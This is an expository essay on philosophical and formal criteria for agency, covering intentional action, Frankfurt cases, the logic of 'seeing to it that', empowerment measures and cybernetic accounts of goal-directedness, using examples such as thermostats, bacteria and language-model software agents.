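# What makes a system an agent: counterfactual and goal-directed criteria

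## The question and the terms it needs

An agent is a system with the capacity to act, and agency is that capacity. The usual example is an adult human. Biologists also apply the word to animals and single cells, economists to firms, and computer scientists to programs that carry out tasks for a user. There is no agreement on what this capacity consists of, and so none on whether all of these are agents in the same sense. One family of answers starts from the idea that an agent can bring about states of the world that do not yet exist, and does so in pursuit of a goal.

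A definition of agency can easily cover everything. Alvarez and Hyman's *Agents and their Actions* begins by describing an agent as something or someone that makes things happen, and notes that ordinary speech applies this broadly, as when we say that beavers build dams and oxygen rusts iron. But if oxygen is an agent, then "agent" just means "cause". Ferrero's *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Agency* makes the same objection to stock phrases such as "make a difference", which also fit the sun causing sunburn and vinegar curdling milk. Defining agency as "the capacity to do things" is safe but uninformative.

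A definition can also be so strict that hardly anything except a person meets it. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) deliberately reserves the term for the capacity to model the world, compare the consequences of alternative actions and pick the best, and treats thermostats and cells as agent-like only in a loose sense. That definition suits a work about whether human-style deliberation could run on purely quantum hardware, but it suits a biologist less well. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) likewise treats the ability to build models of what one's actions would lead to as the essential property of an agent, but leaves open how simple such a model may be.

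*Concepts of Agency* (Moss, 2024) describes the philosopher Samir Okasha's series of agency concepts, which has at one end a minimal concept that requires only a source of action whose motive force is internal. Concepts near that end risk an objection that DiFrisco and Gawne raised against biologists in 2025, that the label "agency" is empty if nobody can tell agency apart from ordinary mechanism or self-stabilisation. *A Matter of Time* (2026) answers that agency in an organism adds something specific, because the organism itself adjusts its interactions with its surroundings in anticipation of what is coming. Whether or not this proposal is right, it has the right form, since a broad definition has to name something that agents have and rusting iron lacks.

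### The standard conception in philosophy

Philosophers have mostly approached agency through action. Harry Frankfurt gave the problem its usual statement when he asked what separates the things an agent does from the things that merely happen to him. *The Problem of Action* gives an example. You trip and fall down a flight of stairs. Buster notices how much sympathy you got and throws himself down the same stairs with some skill. The two falls look alike, but only Buster's is an action.

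The dominant answer, from Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, is that a person is the agent of an event if there is some description of what the person did under which it was intentional. Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, develops this with three cases. I may spill coffee on purpose, spill it on purpose while believing that it is tea, or spill it because you jog my hand. The spill is my action in the first two cases but not in the third. In the second case I did not intentionally spill coffee, but I did intentionally spill what was in the cup, and these are the same event. Likewise, if an officer torpedoes the *Bismarck* in the belief that it is the *Tirpitz*, sinking the *Bismarck* is his action, though he never meant to do it.

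The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* calls this the standard conception and distinguishes it from a standard theory, which adds a claim about causes. According to that theory, an action is intentional when the agent's mental states, such as a desire for some end and a belief about how to get it, cause the action in the right way and also make sense of it from the agent's point of view. The theory needs the phrase "in the right way" because a mental state can cause the matching movement without the person having acted. Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the man hanging on his rope, and whose intention to let go so unnerves him that his grip loosens. *Agency* treats such cases as the most persistent problem for the theory.

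Davidson admitted that picking out actions by means of intention is "to analyse the obscure by appeal to the more obscure", and his introduction to the collected essays concedes that the request for an analysis of agency goes unanswered. His account also addresses a different question from the one that arises for a bacterium or a trading program. He wanted to know which events in a person's life are actions, not whether something can act at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action notes that the question "what makes something an action?" changes with the contrast one has in mind.

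### Reasons for a broader conception

Davidson thought that beliefs and desires require language. Combined with the standard theory, this implies that a dog chasing a ball is not acting. Most people find this hard to accept, and Frankfurt based an argument on that reaction, which *Frankfurt's Argument from Spiders* lays out in steps. There is a contrast between what a spider does and what merely happens to it, and the same contrast exists in human lives. Spiders have no intentions and do not deliberate, so intention cannot explain the contrast for spiders. Since the contrast is the same, intention cannot explain it for humans either.

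The argument is valid, but a defender of the standard theory can dispute its claim that the human and spider cases are the same. They can say that the cases are merely similar, and that the theory was only ever about intentional agency, one central kind among several. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this position as coherent. But it admits a more basic kind of agency, which is what matters here, without giving an account of it. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, makes the related methodological point that starting from human intentional action makes it difficult to say anything positive about simpler forms.

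Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde offer one positive account, "minimal agency". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they require a unified entity, distinguishable from its environment, that does something by itself in accord with a goal or norm. The definition doesn't mention mental representation, and they think bacteria qualify. Skilled human action gives a second reason to broaden the concept of agency, since driving a familiar road or improvising jazz seems to involve very little consulting of one's beliefs and desires. Defenders of the standard theory reply that the consulting need not be conscious, and that such skills usually serve some longer-term intention anyway. This reply is reasonable for jazz musicians but doesn't address bacteria.

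Some of the disagreement is about words. Ferrero distinguishes a weak sense of "intentional", which means little more than having a purpose, from a strong sense that includes planning, knowing what one is doing and why, and being ready to give reasons. Many animals act intentionally in the weak sense, but as far as anyone knows, only humans do so in the full strong sense.

### Capacity and behaviour

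The encyclopedia uses "agency" for the exercise of the capacity to act, whereas Ferrero uses it for the capacity itself. Ferrero's usage is more convenient because a person who is unconscious for an hour is still an agent during that hour. It also lets us say that when someone grabs your arm and moves it, you are still an agent, but not the agent of that movement.

If agency is a capacity, observing a system's behaviour is an unreliable way to find out whether the system has it. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) give the example of poker in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*. The best player at the table may lose because of bad cards, but would probably have won by making decisions the same way with different cards. The loss reflects the deal as much as the player, so an observer would need to see many more hands, or know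 something about how the player decides, to separate skill from luck.

Behaviour can also make something that isn't an agent look like one. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock would score perfectly on reducing the flow of water. Because outward performance alone cannot distinguish an agent from a good imitation, Kagan and colleagues object to definitions that rest only on it, and look instead at how a system processes information internally.

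Accounts differ on how far one may go in imagining better circumstances. Kagan and colleagues hold that a brain keeps its capacity for agency even when the body cannot carry out what the brain intends. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in *Agency from a causal perspective*, use the word differently. In their sense, a completely paralysed person, who has no way to choose between actions, is not an agent. They also make agency relative to the variables under study. In their example, Mr Jones waters his lawn with a sprinkler. Once the sprinkler breaks, he has no agency over the lawn, though he can still walk round the garden. The disagreement seems to be more about what one holds fixed than about paralysis, and a claim that a system "could" do something is incomplete until one specifies what is held fixed.

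### Counterfactuals, interventions and goals

A claim about a capacity is a counterfactual, a statement about what would happen if something were different. To check a counterfactual, we use an intervention, which means we set a variable from outside, in an experiment or a model, and see what changes. In the causal models that Kenton and colleagues use, each variable has an equation that determines its value from other variables and random noise. An intervention on a variable Y, written do(Y = y), replaces the equation for Y with the constant y and leaves every other equation unchanged.

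This differs from observing that Y has the value y. Suppose Mr Jones waters only in dry weather. A neighbour who sees the sprinkler on can then infer that the weather has been dry. If the neighbour turns the sprinkler on by hand, she learns nothing about the weather, but she can see what water does to the grass.

A goal is a state that a system tends to bring about or to keep, whether or not the state now holds. The definition includes keeping a state because, as Ferrero points out, a great deal of agency goes into maintenance, such as looking after one's own health. Ferrero also points out that an agent may pursue a goal by doing nothing for a while, like a sailor who lets the wind move the boat but stands ready to correct the course. A definition that covered only new states and visible effort would exclude both cases.

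### Three readings of one phrase

"Able to bring about a state that is not currently true" covers at least three abilities, and Mr Jones happens to have all of them.

Difference-making is the weakest criterion. It requires only that the system's behaviour determines whether some state comes about. For example, the grass becomes green if Mr Jones turns the sprinkler on, but not if he leaves it off. MacDermott and colleagues call this "influence". It depends only on the behaviour's effects, not on why the behaviour occurred.

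Goal guidance concerns why a system behaves as it does. The behaviour is guided by a state that does not yet hold. Mr Jones waters his lawn because it is brown and he wants it green, and he eases off once it is green. A future green lawn cannot cause him to water, so something in the system or its history must stand in for the missing state. Theories of goals differ over what that is.

Kenton and colleagues propose a definition based on counterfactual adaptation, in which agents are systems that would change their policy if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A policy is the rule that gives a system's action, or the probability of each action, in each situation. For example, if the lawn Mr Jones waters were replaced with a variety of grass that needs hardly any water, and he had a chance to find out, he would water less.

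A thermostat can have some of these abilities without having all of them. It switches a heater on when a room falls below the set point, or target temperature. Suppose the set point is 20 degrees and the room is at 17. The thermostat makes a difference, because whether the room warms up depends on what it does. On an undemanding view of goals, it also has goal guidance, since the gap between 17 and 20 switches the heater on. Now suppose an engineer alters the heater so that it cools the room. Kenton and colleagues note that an existing thermostat does not adapt to this change. It keeps switching the machine on because the room is cold, and the room gets colder.

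### Levels of organisation and levels of description

The word "level" has two meanings, and arguments about agency often shift from one to the other. A level of organisation is a scale at which parts form a whole, such as a cell, organism or colony. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) treats these levels as nested, with entities at higher levels containing those at lower ones. For example, an ant and its colony are two objects, and the colony contains the ant.

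A level of description is one of several ways of describing the same object. Kagan and colleagues mention the neuroscientist David Marr's scheme, which distinguishes the problem a system solves, the procedure it follows, and the physical material that carries out the procedure. For example, one can describe the same thermostat as keeping a room near 20 degrees or as a metal strip that bends and closes a circuit.

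The objection that a program "merely executes code" redescribes the same system in less flattering terms, but the objection that a company never acts, and only its employees do, is about different objects, so the two need different answers. Nested systems, which contain or sit inside other candidates for agency, are harder still to judge because, as Kagan and colleagues remark, it is often unclear where such a system ends and its environment begins. Ferrero's list of doubtful cases extends from the person down to the heart and the single cell, and up to social groups and institutions.

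### Seven test cases

Seven systems between them raise most of the difficulties.

The simplest example is a ball in a bowl. It rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the side and returns if knocked away. From the outside, this looks like persistence in pursuing a goal. Ferrero wants to exclude physical systems that simply drift to equilibrium, but grants that the hard part is saying exactly what they lack. Unlike the ball, a thermostat has a set point and measures how far the temperature is from it. Kagan and colleagues report that some accounts would count a sufficiently complex thermostat as an agent, and that most people would be reluctant to agree.

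A bacterium keeps itself alive but has nothing that most philosophers would call a belief. A rat can learn the outcomes of its actions, and an experimenter can change those outcomes and observe how the rat responds. Questions that are speculative for other systems can therefore be studied by experiment in rats.

Each ant in a colony has some claim to be an agent, and the people in a corporation have a stronger one. Yet Kenton and colleagues use a firm that sets its prices to maximise profit as a straightforward example of an agent, because it would probably charge different prices if its customers responded differently to price. The case is less straightforward on the standard theory, since one must first ask whether it makes sense to attribute beliefs and desires to a group.

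The newest case is a software agent built on a language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it. The surrounding program lets the model choose steps such as searching files or running code, shows it the results, and lets it choose again. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) characterises such systems as persistent, goal-directed computation that generates its courses of action as it goes, in an environment nobody has fully specified. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) sets a stricter standard, which requires a lasting and measurable effect on the environment, multi-step planning towards objectives, and a record of the environment's state that persists between interactions. Basic chatbots fail this standard, and a well-equipped software agent could pass it, while a bacterium,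 which plans nothing, presumably could not. Barandiaran and colleagues reach the opposite result for the software agent and the bacterium, because their minimal agency requires a self-maintaining metabolism, which no software has.

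## Ability: making true what would not otherwise be true

Philosophers have mostly studied difference-making, the weakest of the three criteria, under the name of ability. On the traditional account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) calls the conditional analysis, a person can do something if and only if she would do it if she tried. This fits ordinary judgement over a wide range of cases. Most adults would stand up if they tried, but would fail to lift a car. David Hume similarly described liberty as a power to act or not act as the will determines, which everyone has except prisoners in chains.

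### Trying and succeeding

Keith Lehrer imagined a man with a pathological aversion to small red sweets. His arm works, and he would take one if he chose to, but he cannot bring himself to choose it. The conditional is true of him, yet it seems wrong to say that he can take a red sweet. Davidson suggested replacing "tries" in the analysis with having beliefs and desires that would make the action reasonable. This doesn't help, because the man is incapable of wanting the sweet.

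The conditional can also be false of someone who has the ability. A good golfer who misses an easy putt was presumably able to sink it, but she tried and failed, so it is false that she would have succeeded if she had tried. A defender of the analysis can reply by distinguishing general from specific ability. A trained tennis player at the service line with racket and ball has the specific ability to serve, while the same player miles from any court has only the general ability. If the conditional analysis is about specific ability, it implies that the golfer lacked that ability on this occasion, though she may still have had the general ability. This reply answers the golfer case but not the case of the man with the sweets.

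Michael Smith, Kadri Vihvelin and Michael Fara have tried to keep the idea behind the analysis while giving up the simple conditional. A crystal glass packed in styrofoam is still fragile, although it would not break if someone struck it. Philosophers say that the packing masks the glass's disposition to break. Perhaps an ability, like a disposition, can survive when its conditional is false, so Fara defines an ability as a disposition to do the thing when one tries. Vetter and Jaster argue in *Dispositional accounts of abilities* (2017) that this approach inherits some of the problems of the conditional analysis.

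Trying is an awkward notion for a theory that has to cover bacteria and software. We could instead intervene by setting the system's output from outside and seeing what follows. This test applies to anything that has an output, but it is more permissive than one based on trying. If an experimenter made the man's fingers close on a red sweet, he would be holding a red sweet, so by this test he has the power that Lehrer wanted to deny him.

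Another approach treats ability as a kind of possibility. On this view, someone can do a thing if she does it in some possible situation that shares certain facts with the actual one. The difficulty is deciding which facts to hold fixed. Jane can ride her bike given the state of her body and her training, but not given that a thief has taken the bike. Christian List proposes holding fixed the facts at the level of the agent and letting the underlying physical facts vary.

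Anthony Kenny raised two objections to any account that treats ability as possibility. First, a hopeless darts player may hit the bullseye once, so hitting it was possible for him, but he doesn't have the ability. Second, anyone can pick a card that is red or black from a face-down pack without being able to pick either color on request. Possibility differs from ability here, because if it is possible that a card is red or black, then either it is possible that it is red or it is possible that it is black. One response is to require success across a set of possible situations, not just in one.

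### Seeing to it that

Nuel Belnap, Michael Perloff and John Horty developed a logic of agency built around the phrase "sees to it that", or "stit" for short. In *Backwards and Forwards in the Modal Logic of Agency*, Belnap (1991) models time as a tree. Each moment has one past and several possible futures, and a history is one complete path through the tree. At every moment each agent has a set of choices, and each choice is the group of histories that remain open once the agent has made it. An agent can therefore rule out some futures but rarely select a single one.

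Suppose Mr Jones, the gardener, is deciding whether to turn on his sprinkler, and it may or may not rain. In the diagram, time runs upwards, and the two boxes are his choices at moment m.

```
    h1         h2            h3         h4
  no rain     rain          rain      no rain
  grass wet  grass wet    grass wet   grass dry
      \       /               \        /
  +------------------+------------------+
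  |   sprinkler on   |   sprinkler off  |
  +------------------+------------------+
                  moment m
```

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Action* (2009) gives exact conditions for the "deliberative" version of the operator. Let H be the set of all histories through m, C(h) the choice that contains history h, and |φ| the set of histories on which a statement φ is true. Then on history h, at m, the agent sees to it that φ if and only if

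1. C(h) ⊆ |φ|, so φ is true on every history that the agent's choice leaves open (the positive condition), and
2. |φ| ≠ H, so φ is false on at least one history through m (the negative condition).

Let φ be "the grass will be wet this evening". On h1, Mr Jones turns the sprinkler on. The grass is wet on both histories in that box, and it is dry on h4, so he sees to it that the grass will be wet. On h3, he leaves the sprinkler off and rain wets the grass anyway. He doesn't see to it that the grass will be wet, because his choice also leaves h4 open. He never sees to it that it rains, since each of his choices leaves both rain and no rain possible.

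Now suppose that rain is certain. Only h2 and h3 remain, and the grass is wet on both. Turning on the sprinkler still satisfies the positive condition but no longer the negative one. An older operator, named after the logician Brian Chellas, has only the positive condition. *Session 9*, a set of course notes from Ruhr University Bochum, shows that under this operator, if rain is inevitable, every agent "sees to it" that it rains, whatever she chooses. Every agent also sees to it that every logical truth holds. Adding the negative condition rules out both results.

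The negative condition makes the notion counterfactual because it concerns a history that need not be the actual one. It also implies that the agent had another option that would not have guaranteed the result, since if φ is true on every history in the choice she makes, any history on which φ is false must lie in a different choice. This is weaker than saying that the result would have failed if she had chosen differently. If Mr Jones had left the sprinkler off, for example, rain might have produced the same result. Strictly, then, the deliberative operator covers making true what *might* not otherwise have been true.

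Belnap's own definition in the 1991 paper is applied at the time of the outcome. A present fact counts as an agent's doing if some earlier choice of hers guaranteed it, and if the fact might have failed to hold at that same instant on another history open when she chose. The other definition uses the same two ideas but applies them at the time of the choice.

The logic can account for Kenny's cards. Drawing a card guarantees that the agent holds a red or black card, but leaves open histories on which it is red and histories on which it is black. The agent can therefore see to the disjunction without being able to see to either half. The lucky darts player didn't see to it that he hit the bullseye, because his throw could still have missed. The logic also covers refraining. A student who slacks refrains from passing her exam only if she could have seen to it that she passed. She doesn't refrain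 from making it rain, because she couldn't have seen to that. The Ruhr University Bochum notes prove that, under these definitions, an agent can see to something if and only if she can refrain from it.

But the positive condition is too demanding for most real skills. If a gust of wind could have spoiled the golfer's putt, she did not strictly see to it that the ball went in, even if it did. Romy Jaster's account of ability requires only that a person succeed in a high enough proportion of the relevant situations in which they intend to. According to *Responsibility in NonProbabilistic STIT*, the logic also cannot fully encode causal reasoning as structural causal models can, although it can be used to determine whether a result would follow if an agent did something.

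Belnap postulates agents and their choices rather than deriving them from anything else. He allows a set of choices to have just one member, which he thinks describes us when we are asleep and perhaps most of the time. He sets aside the "action" of programs and starter motors as action in a wide, mechanical sense. The logic describes what agents do once we know which things are agents and what their options are, so we can't use it to determine whether a bacterium or a trading program is an agent.

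### Frankfurt's standby device

The negative condition faces a problem from an example that Frankfurt (1969) devised in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* to refute the principle that nobody is morally responsible for an action he could not have avoided. A man named Black wants another man, Jones, to perform a certain action, but prefers not to reveal his involvement. He waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. Black can tell in advance what Jones will decide, perhaps because Jones's face always twitches before one decision and never before the other. If Jones is about to decide against the action, Black will do whatever it takes to guarantee it, using a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct manipulation of Jones's brain. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, and Black does nothing. A machine, or natural forces that involve no design, could take Black's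 place in the example.

Frankfurt concludes that Jones is exactly as responsible as he would have been without Black. The case also bears on agency. Jones plainly acts, but the action takes place on every history through the moment of decision, so the negative condition fails and the deliberative operator implies that Jones did not see to it. Since Black never intervened, this would mean that nobody did.

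One reply, which *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* calls the "flicker of freedom" response, is that the description of the result is too coarse. Black's device needs some earlier sign to react to, and Jones could have avoided giving that sign. So he could still settle whether he acted on his own or under compulsion, though not whether the action took place. Frankfurt grants that this much is "in a way up to him". But the reply defends the operator only if Jones chooses the sign. A twitch that precedes the decision looks more like something that happens to him, in which case the histories do not divide at one of his choices.

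Another reply is that Jones keeps his general ability to do otherwise, and the standby device masks it as styrofoam masks the fragility of a glass. Smith, Vihvelin and Fara have all argued this. Randolph Clarke objects that if something would stop me from doing a thing, and neither its presence nor its effect is up to me, then it isn't up to me whether I use whatever capacity I have. Clarke is right about this occasion, on which Jones lacks the specific ability to do otherwise. But a criterion of agency concerns what a system can do in general, and Jones meets it because his decision would settle the matter again once Black was no longer ready to intervene.

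So difference-making is still a condition on having the capacity to act, but we can't use it to test whether a particular event was an action. Frankfurt's explanation is that we could remove Black from the story without changing what happened or why. The deed is Jones's own because of the process that actually led to it, and comparing outcomes leaves that process out.

### Measuring control: empowerment

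"Sees to it that" is all or nothing. In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a graded measure, empowerment, which uses Claude Shannon's theory of communication. They treat the world as a channel through which a system sends messages to itself. The input is the system's action, A, and the output is what its sensors register afterwards, S. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, the greatest amount of information that the action can pass to the later sensed state:

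E = max I(A; S), where I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A).

H(S) is the uncertainty about the later state, in bits, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once we know which action the system took. The maximum is over all probability distributions over the available actions.

Suppose a robot on a square grid can sense its own position. It has five actions: move north, south, east or west, or stay put. A move into a wall leaves it where it is. Nothing is random, so the action determines the result, and H(S | A) is zero. The empowerment is therefore the largest possible value of H(S). With n attainable positions, that value is log₂ n, which the robot reaches by making each position equally likely.

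| Where the robot is | Positions it can be in one step later | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| In the open | 5 | log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits |
| Against one wall | 4 | log₂ 4 = 2 bits |
| In a corner | 3 | log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits |
| In a sealed cell | 1 | log₂ 1 = 0 bits |

In the corner, two of the four moves hit a wall and have the same effect as staying. If the robot chose among its five actions with equal probability, it would stay in the corner three times out of five, and its actions would transmit only about 1.37 bits. To reach the maximum of 1.58 bits, it has to give each open move a probability of one third and divide the remaining third among the three actions that leave it in place. In the open, two steps can take the robot to any of 13 positions, so its two-step empowerment is log₂ 13, or about 3.70 bits.

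Variety in outcomes counts towards empowerment only if the system's actions are responsible for it. If a gale blew the robot to a random neighbouring square whatever action it took, the robot's position would be very uncertain but its empowerment would be zero. Empowerment can also measure partial influence. If a system has two actions, each of which produces its own outcome 90% of the time and the other outcome 10% of the time, it can't guarantee either outcome. It therefore can't see to either one in the sense of the logic, but its empowerment is about 0.53 bits. A measure of partial influence describes the golfer better than one that recognises only guaranteed outcomes.

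A system's empowerment depends on where it is. The robot in the sealed cell has the same motors and program as the robot in the open, but nothing it does affects what it senses. In Vihvelin's terms, empowerment is a wide ability, one that depends on surroundings as well as internal make-up, and a low score isn't evidence that the system isn't an agent. A prisoner in chains is an agent but would also score low. The score also depends on the sensors. If the robot could detect only whether it was touching a wall, its one-step empowerment in the middle of a large room would be zero, even though it could move freely.

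### Reading action off counterfactual trajectories

To calculate empowerment, one must first know which variables are the system's actions. This is not obvious in some worlds, such as a cellular automaton, a grid of cells in which a fixed rule determines each cell's next state from its current state and those of its neighbours. Because the rule determines everything that happens, patterns in the grid seem unable to act. Biehl and Polani (2017), in *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*, look for a definition of action that applies even to these patterns.

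They note that Takashi Ikegami and Makoto Taiji had already proposed, in 1998, that the alternative courses open to players in a game could serve as signs of their autonomy. Biehl and Polani build the capacity to act itself out of such alternatives. An entity, in their framework, is a pattern that extends over both space and time, and one decides by some separate criterion which patterns count. Each entity is already fixed from beginning to end, including the results of anything it did, so they compare it with others. An entity acts at time t if there is a second entity, in another possible history of the same world, such that

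- at t the two entities occupy the same cells,
- at t everything outside those cells is identical in the two histories, and
- at the next step the two entities differ.

The entity's next action differs between the two histories even though its surroundings are the same, so the surroundings alone do not determine that action. An observer elsewhere in the grid could not predict it, because the observer is part of the surroundings and is in the same state in both histories.

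This counterfactual differs in kind from the one in the logic of "seeing to it that". Belnap's histories branch from a single moment, so nobody has a real choice in a deterministic world, where nothing branches. Biehl and Polani can compare two histories even under deterministic rules, because their histories already differ inside the entity.

The definition does not require a goal. It also counts purely random events as actions, since nothing in the surroundings determines them. Biehl and Polani find this counterintuitive. They leave it to the choice of entities, or to a later account of goal-directedness, to exclude such events, and say they have no formal definition of goal-directedness. They also point out that random number generators can be useful, so excluding randomness altogether might be a mistake.

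### Equal control, opposite results

All these measures track how much a system can affect, not whether the effects benefit the system. LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026), in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, use a simple construction to show that the gap between influence and benefit can be as large as possible.

The environment poses a challenge W, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A sensor passes W to an internal memory, the memory determines an action, and the action produces a response R. The task is to make R equal to W. Each of the three links has some chance of flipping the bit. LuValle and colleagues compare two controllers, one that passes on the bit in its memory and one that always reverses it.

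Without noise, the first controller always succeeds and the second always fails, yet each link carries the same amount of information in both. Shannon information measures how well one can work out the input from the output, and a reply that is always wrong reveals the right answer as surely as one that is always right. With error rates of 10% at the sensor, 5% in the memory and 10% at the output, the links carry 0.53, 0.71 and 0.53 bits in both controllers. The first succeeds 78.8% of the time and the second 21.2%, and simulations with 100,000 trials each agree with these figures. A formula that uses only the three information values therefore cannot distinguish the two controllers.

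The same paper proves that control matters for success at this task. If a controller errs with probability ε, where ε is less than one half, each link must carry at least 1 − h(ε) bits, where h(ε) is the uncertainty, in bits, of an event with probability ε. For an error rate of 21.2%, each link must carry at least about 0.25 bits. The proof assumes that the controller can't predict the challenge, that no single response suits every challenge, and that the challenge can affect the response only through these links. Under those assumptions, influence is necessary but not sufficient for regulation.

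Influence is also common. LuValle and colleagues examined 2,000 pairs of cellular automaton rules, with one rule governing a small region and the other its surroundings. They flipped single cells and tracked the effects. In 1,625 of the pairs, changes lasted inside the region and crossed its boundary in at least one direction. None of these regions had a task to succeed or fail at.

Empowerment has the same limitation, and LuValle and colleagues describe it as a measure of possible control, not of benefit. It is a maximum over all the ways a system might act, so it doesn't depend on how the system actually acts. Two robots on the same square have equal empowerment even if one heads for its charger and the other heads away from it.

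### The thermostat

A thermostat passes the plain test of difference-making, and if its sensor always distinguishes a heated room from an unheated one, its empowerment is one bit. Cutting the wire to the heater reduces this to zero. Replacing the heater with a cooler, as in the example of the engineer, restores it to one bit. The thermostat then has as much control over the temperature as before, but it drives the room away from 20 degrees instead of keeping it there. This makes it a real-life version of the controller that reverses every bit.

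Stricter versions of the criterion can exclude the thermostat, but they do so by assuming that the householder has open options of a kind that the thermostat lacks. On Belnap's account, if a temperature of 17 degrees leaves the switch only one possible position, the thermostat has a single option and so does not see to anything. The householder who installed it sees to it that the room stays warm. Helen Steward similarly holds that agents have two-way powers, which they can exercise or not in exactly the same circumstances, whereas a mere object, such as a glass that breaks whenever something strikes it, has only one-way powers. If human decisions have sufficient causes too, these views no longer distinguish the householder from the thermostat.

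Biehl and Polani's definition gives an odder result. A thermostat whose switch depends only on the current temperature never acts, because the same room always produces the same next switch position. But many real thermostats switch on at one temperature, such as 19 degrees, switch off at a higher one, such as 21, and stay as they are in between. At 20 degrees the heater may be on or off, depending on whether the room has been warming up or cooling down, and it will stay that way at the next step. This thermostat therefore acts if the heater counts as part of it, the room is described by its temperature alone, and both histories count as entities. The result is odd because a small gap between two temperatures is hardly what separates agents from everything else.

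We can reasonably say that the thermostat makes a difference, but this shows very little about whether it is an agent, since a rock in a pipe also makes a difference to the flow of water. Neither counting options nor measuring influence shows that the working thermostat switches on *because* the room is too cold, or that it brings the room back to 20 degrees after someone opens a window. Many theories of goals rely on this kind of persistence. The miswired thermostat has just as much influence, but its output doesn't have the right relation to the set point.

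## Goals: being directed at a state that does not yet exist

We say that a thermostat switches the heater on in order to bring the room to 20 degrees. But the room is at 17 degrees when the heater comes on, and a state that doesn't exist yet can't cause anything. *Goal-directedness*, an entry in the online systems theory reference Principia Cybernetica Web, remarks that the idea of a future state influencing the present seems almost mystical to a scientist in Newton's tradition. If goals explain behaviour, they must do so through something that already exists when the behaviour occurs.

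### Purpose as feedback

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), argued that feedback is what directs a system at a state that does not yet exist. Their paper became a founding document of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. They called behaviour purposeful if we may interpret it as directed at a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in space or time, with another object or event. They admitted that this definition is loose. Taylor, in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), pointed out that they never define "correlation", and that by their definition of behaviour a motionless object is behaving whenever things move around it.

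They describe the mechanism more exactly as negative feedback, in which the gap between an object's present state and its goal controls what the object does, and its actions tend to close the gap. In a thermostat set to 20 degrees, the loop works as follows.

1. The sensor registers the temperature of the room, 17 degrees.
2. The device compares this reading with the set point. The difference, or error, is 3 degrees.
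3. The error closes a switch and the heater comes on.
4. The room warms to 18 degrees. The sensor registers the change, the error falls to 2 degrees, and the heater stays on.
5. At 20 degrees the error is zero and the heater goes off. The room then cools, an error reappears, and the cycle starts again.

Every cause in this list comes before its effect. The warm room doesn't exist at step 2, but the dial setting does, and the device compares its reading with that setting. In the miswired thermostat, the first two steps are the same, but at step 3 the switch starts a cooler, so the error grows.

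Rosenblueth and colleagues thought that teleology, the explanation of things by their purposes, had fallen into disrepute mainly because people took it to require causes that come after their effects. Feedback requires no such causes and is compatible with determinism. It also separates machines that have a purpose of their own from machines that merely serve one. A torpedo that steers by the sound of a ship is moving towards a final condition, while the hands of a clock are not, even though people build clocks for a purpose.

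A snake's strike at a frog is harder to classify. The strike is too fast for the snake to correct, so Rosenblueth and colleagues call it purposeful but without feedback, although they also write that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. The two statements are consistent only if a signal from the frog before the strike counts as feedback. When feedback operates throughout a movement, it can fail by overcorrecting. A machine that overcorrects as it chases a moving light will swing from side to side in growing arcs and miss. Patients with damage to the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, do something very similar when they lift a glass of water to their mouths. Rosenblueth and colleagues took this as a sign that the cerebellum regulates feedback in voluntary movement.

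### Persistence and plasticity

Other writers looked for signs of a goal that an observer could check without looking inside the system. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, trace this approach to Gerd Sommerhoff and Richard Braithwaite. Sommerhoff, in 1950, required a system to modify its behaviour with respect to its target, and Braithwaite required it to move towards the goal under a variety of circumstances. The philosopher Ernest Nagel combined the two ideas, and Bedau gives Nagel's definitions in *Goal-directed systems and the good*. Behaviour is *plastic* with respect to a state if the system can reach that state by different paths or from different starting points. It is *persistent* if the system can, within limits, adjust to events that would otherwise keep it from the state.

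Nagel's standard example is the proportion of water in a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90%. If the animal drinks, the proportion rises. The kidneys then remove water from the blood faster, and the muscles release less water into it. Nagel defines goal-directedness for a system in a state G that depends on the states of several of its parts. Some changes in one part would push the system out of G if the other parts stayed as they were. The system is directed towards G if, for some range of such changes, the other parts change so that it stays in G or returns to it. The wider the range, the more goal-directed the system.

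These are counterfactual conditions, and we can test them by intervention. To find out whether a thermostat is persistent, we open a window.

### The ball in the bowl

A ball in a bowl meets both conditions, since it reaches the bottom and returns there when displaced. If a goal is broadly defined as a state that a system tends to bring about, the bottom of the bowl is a goal. Nagel wanted to exclude such cases, because otherwise nearly every process that settles down would count as goal-directed. He therefore required the variables controlling the system to be independent, meaning that the value of one at a given moment is compatible with any value of the others. The ball fails this requirement because, under the laws of motion, its displacement determines the force that returns it to the bottom.

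Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, calls this requirement "somewhat obscure", and Bedau shows why by testing six versions of it. If it means only that two independent variables must govern the system, a pendulum hanging from a rubber band qualifies, since its behaviour depends on gravity and on the temperature, which changes the length of the band. If it means that two independent forces must restore the system, a pendulum with a steel bob above a magnet qualifies. Requiring the restoring forces to be coordinated excludes this second pendulum, but it also excludes the kidneys and muscles, because each responds separately to the water in the blood. If what disturbs the system must be independent of what restores it, most real goal-directed systems fail, since they work by matching the restoring response to the disturbance.

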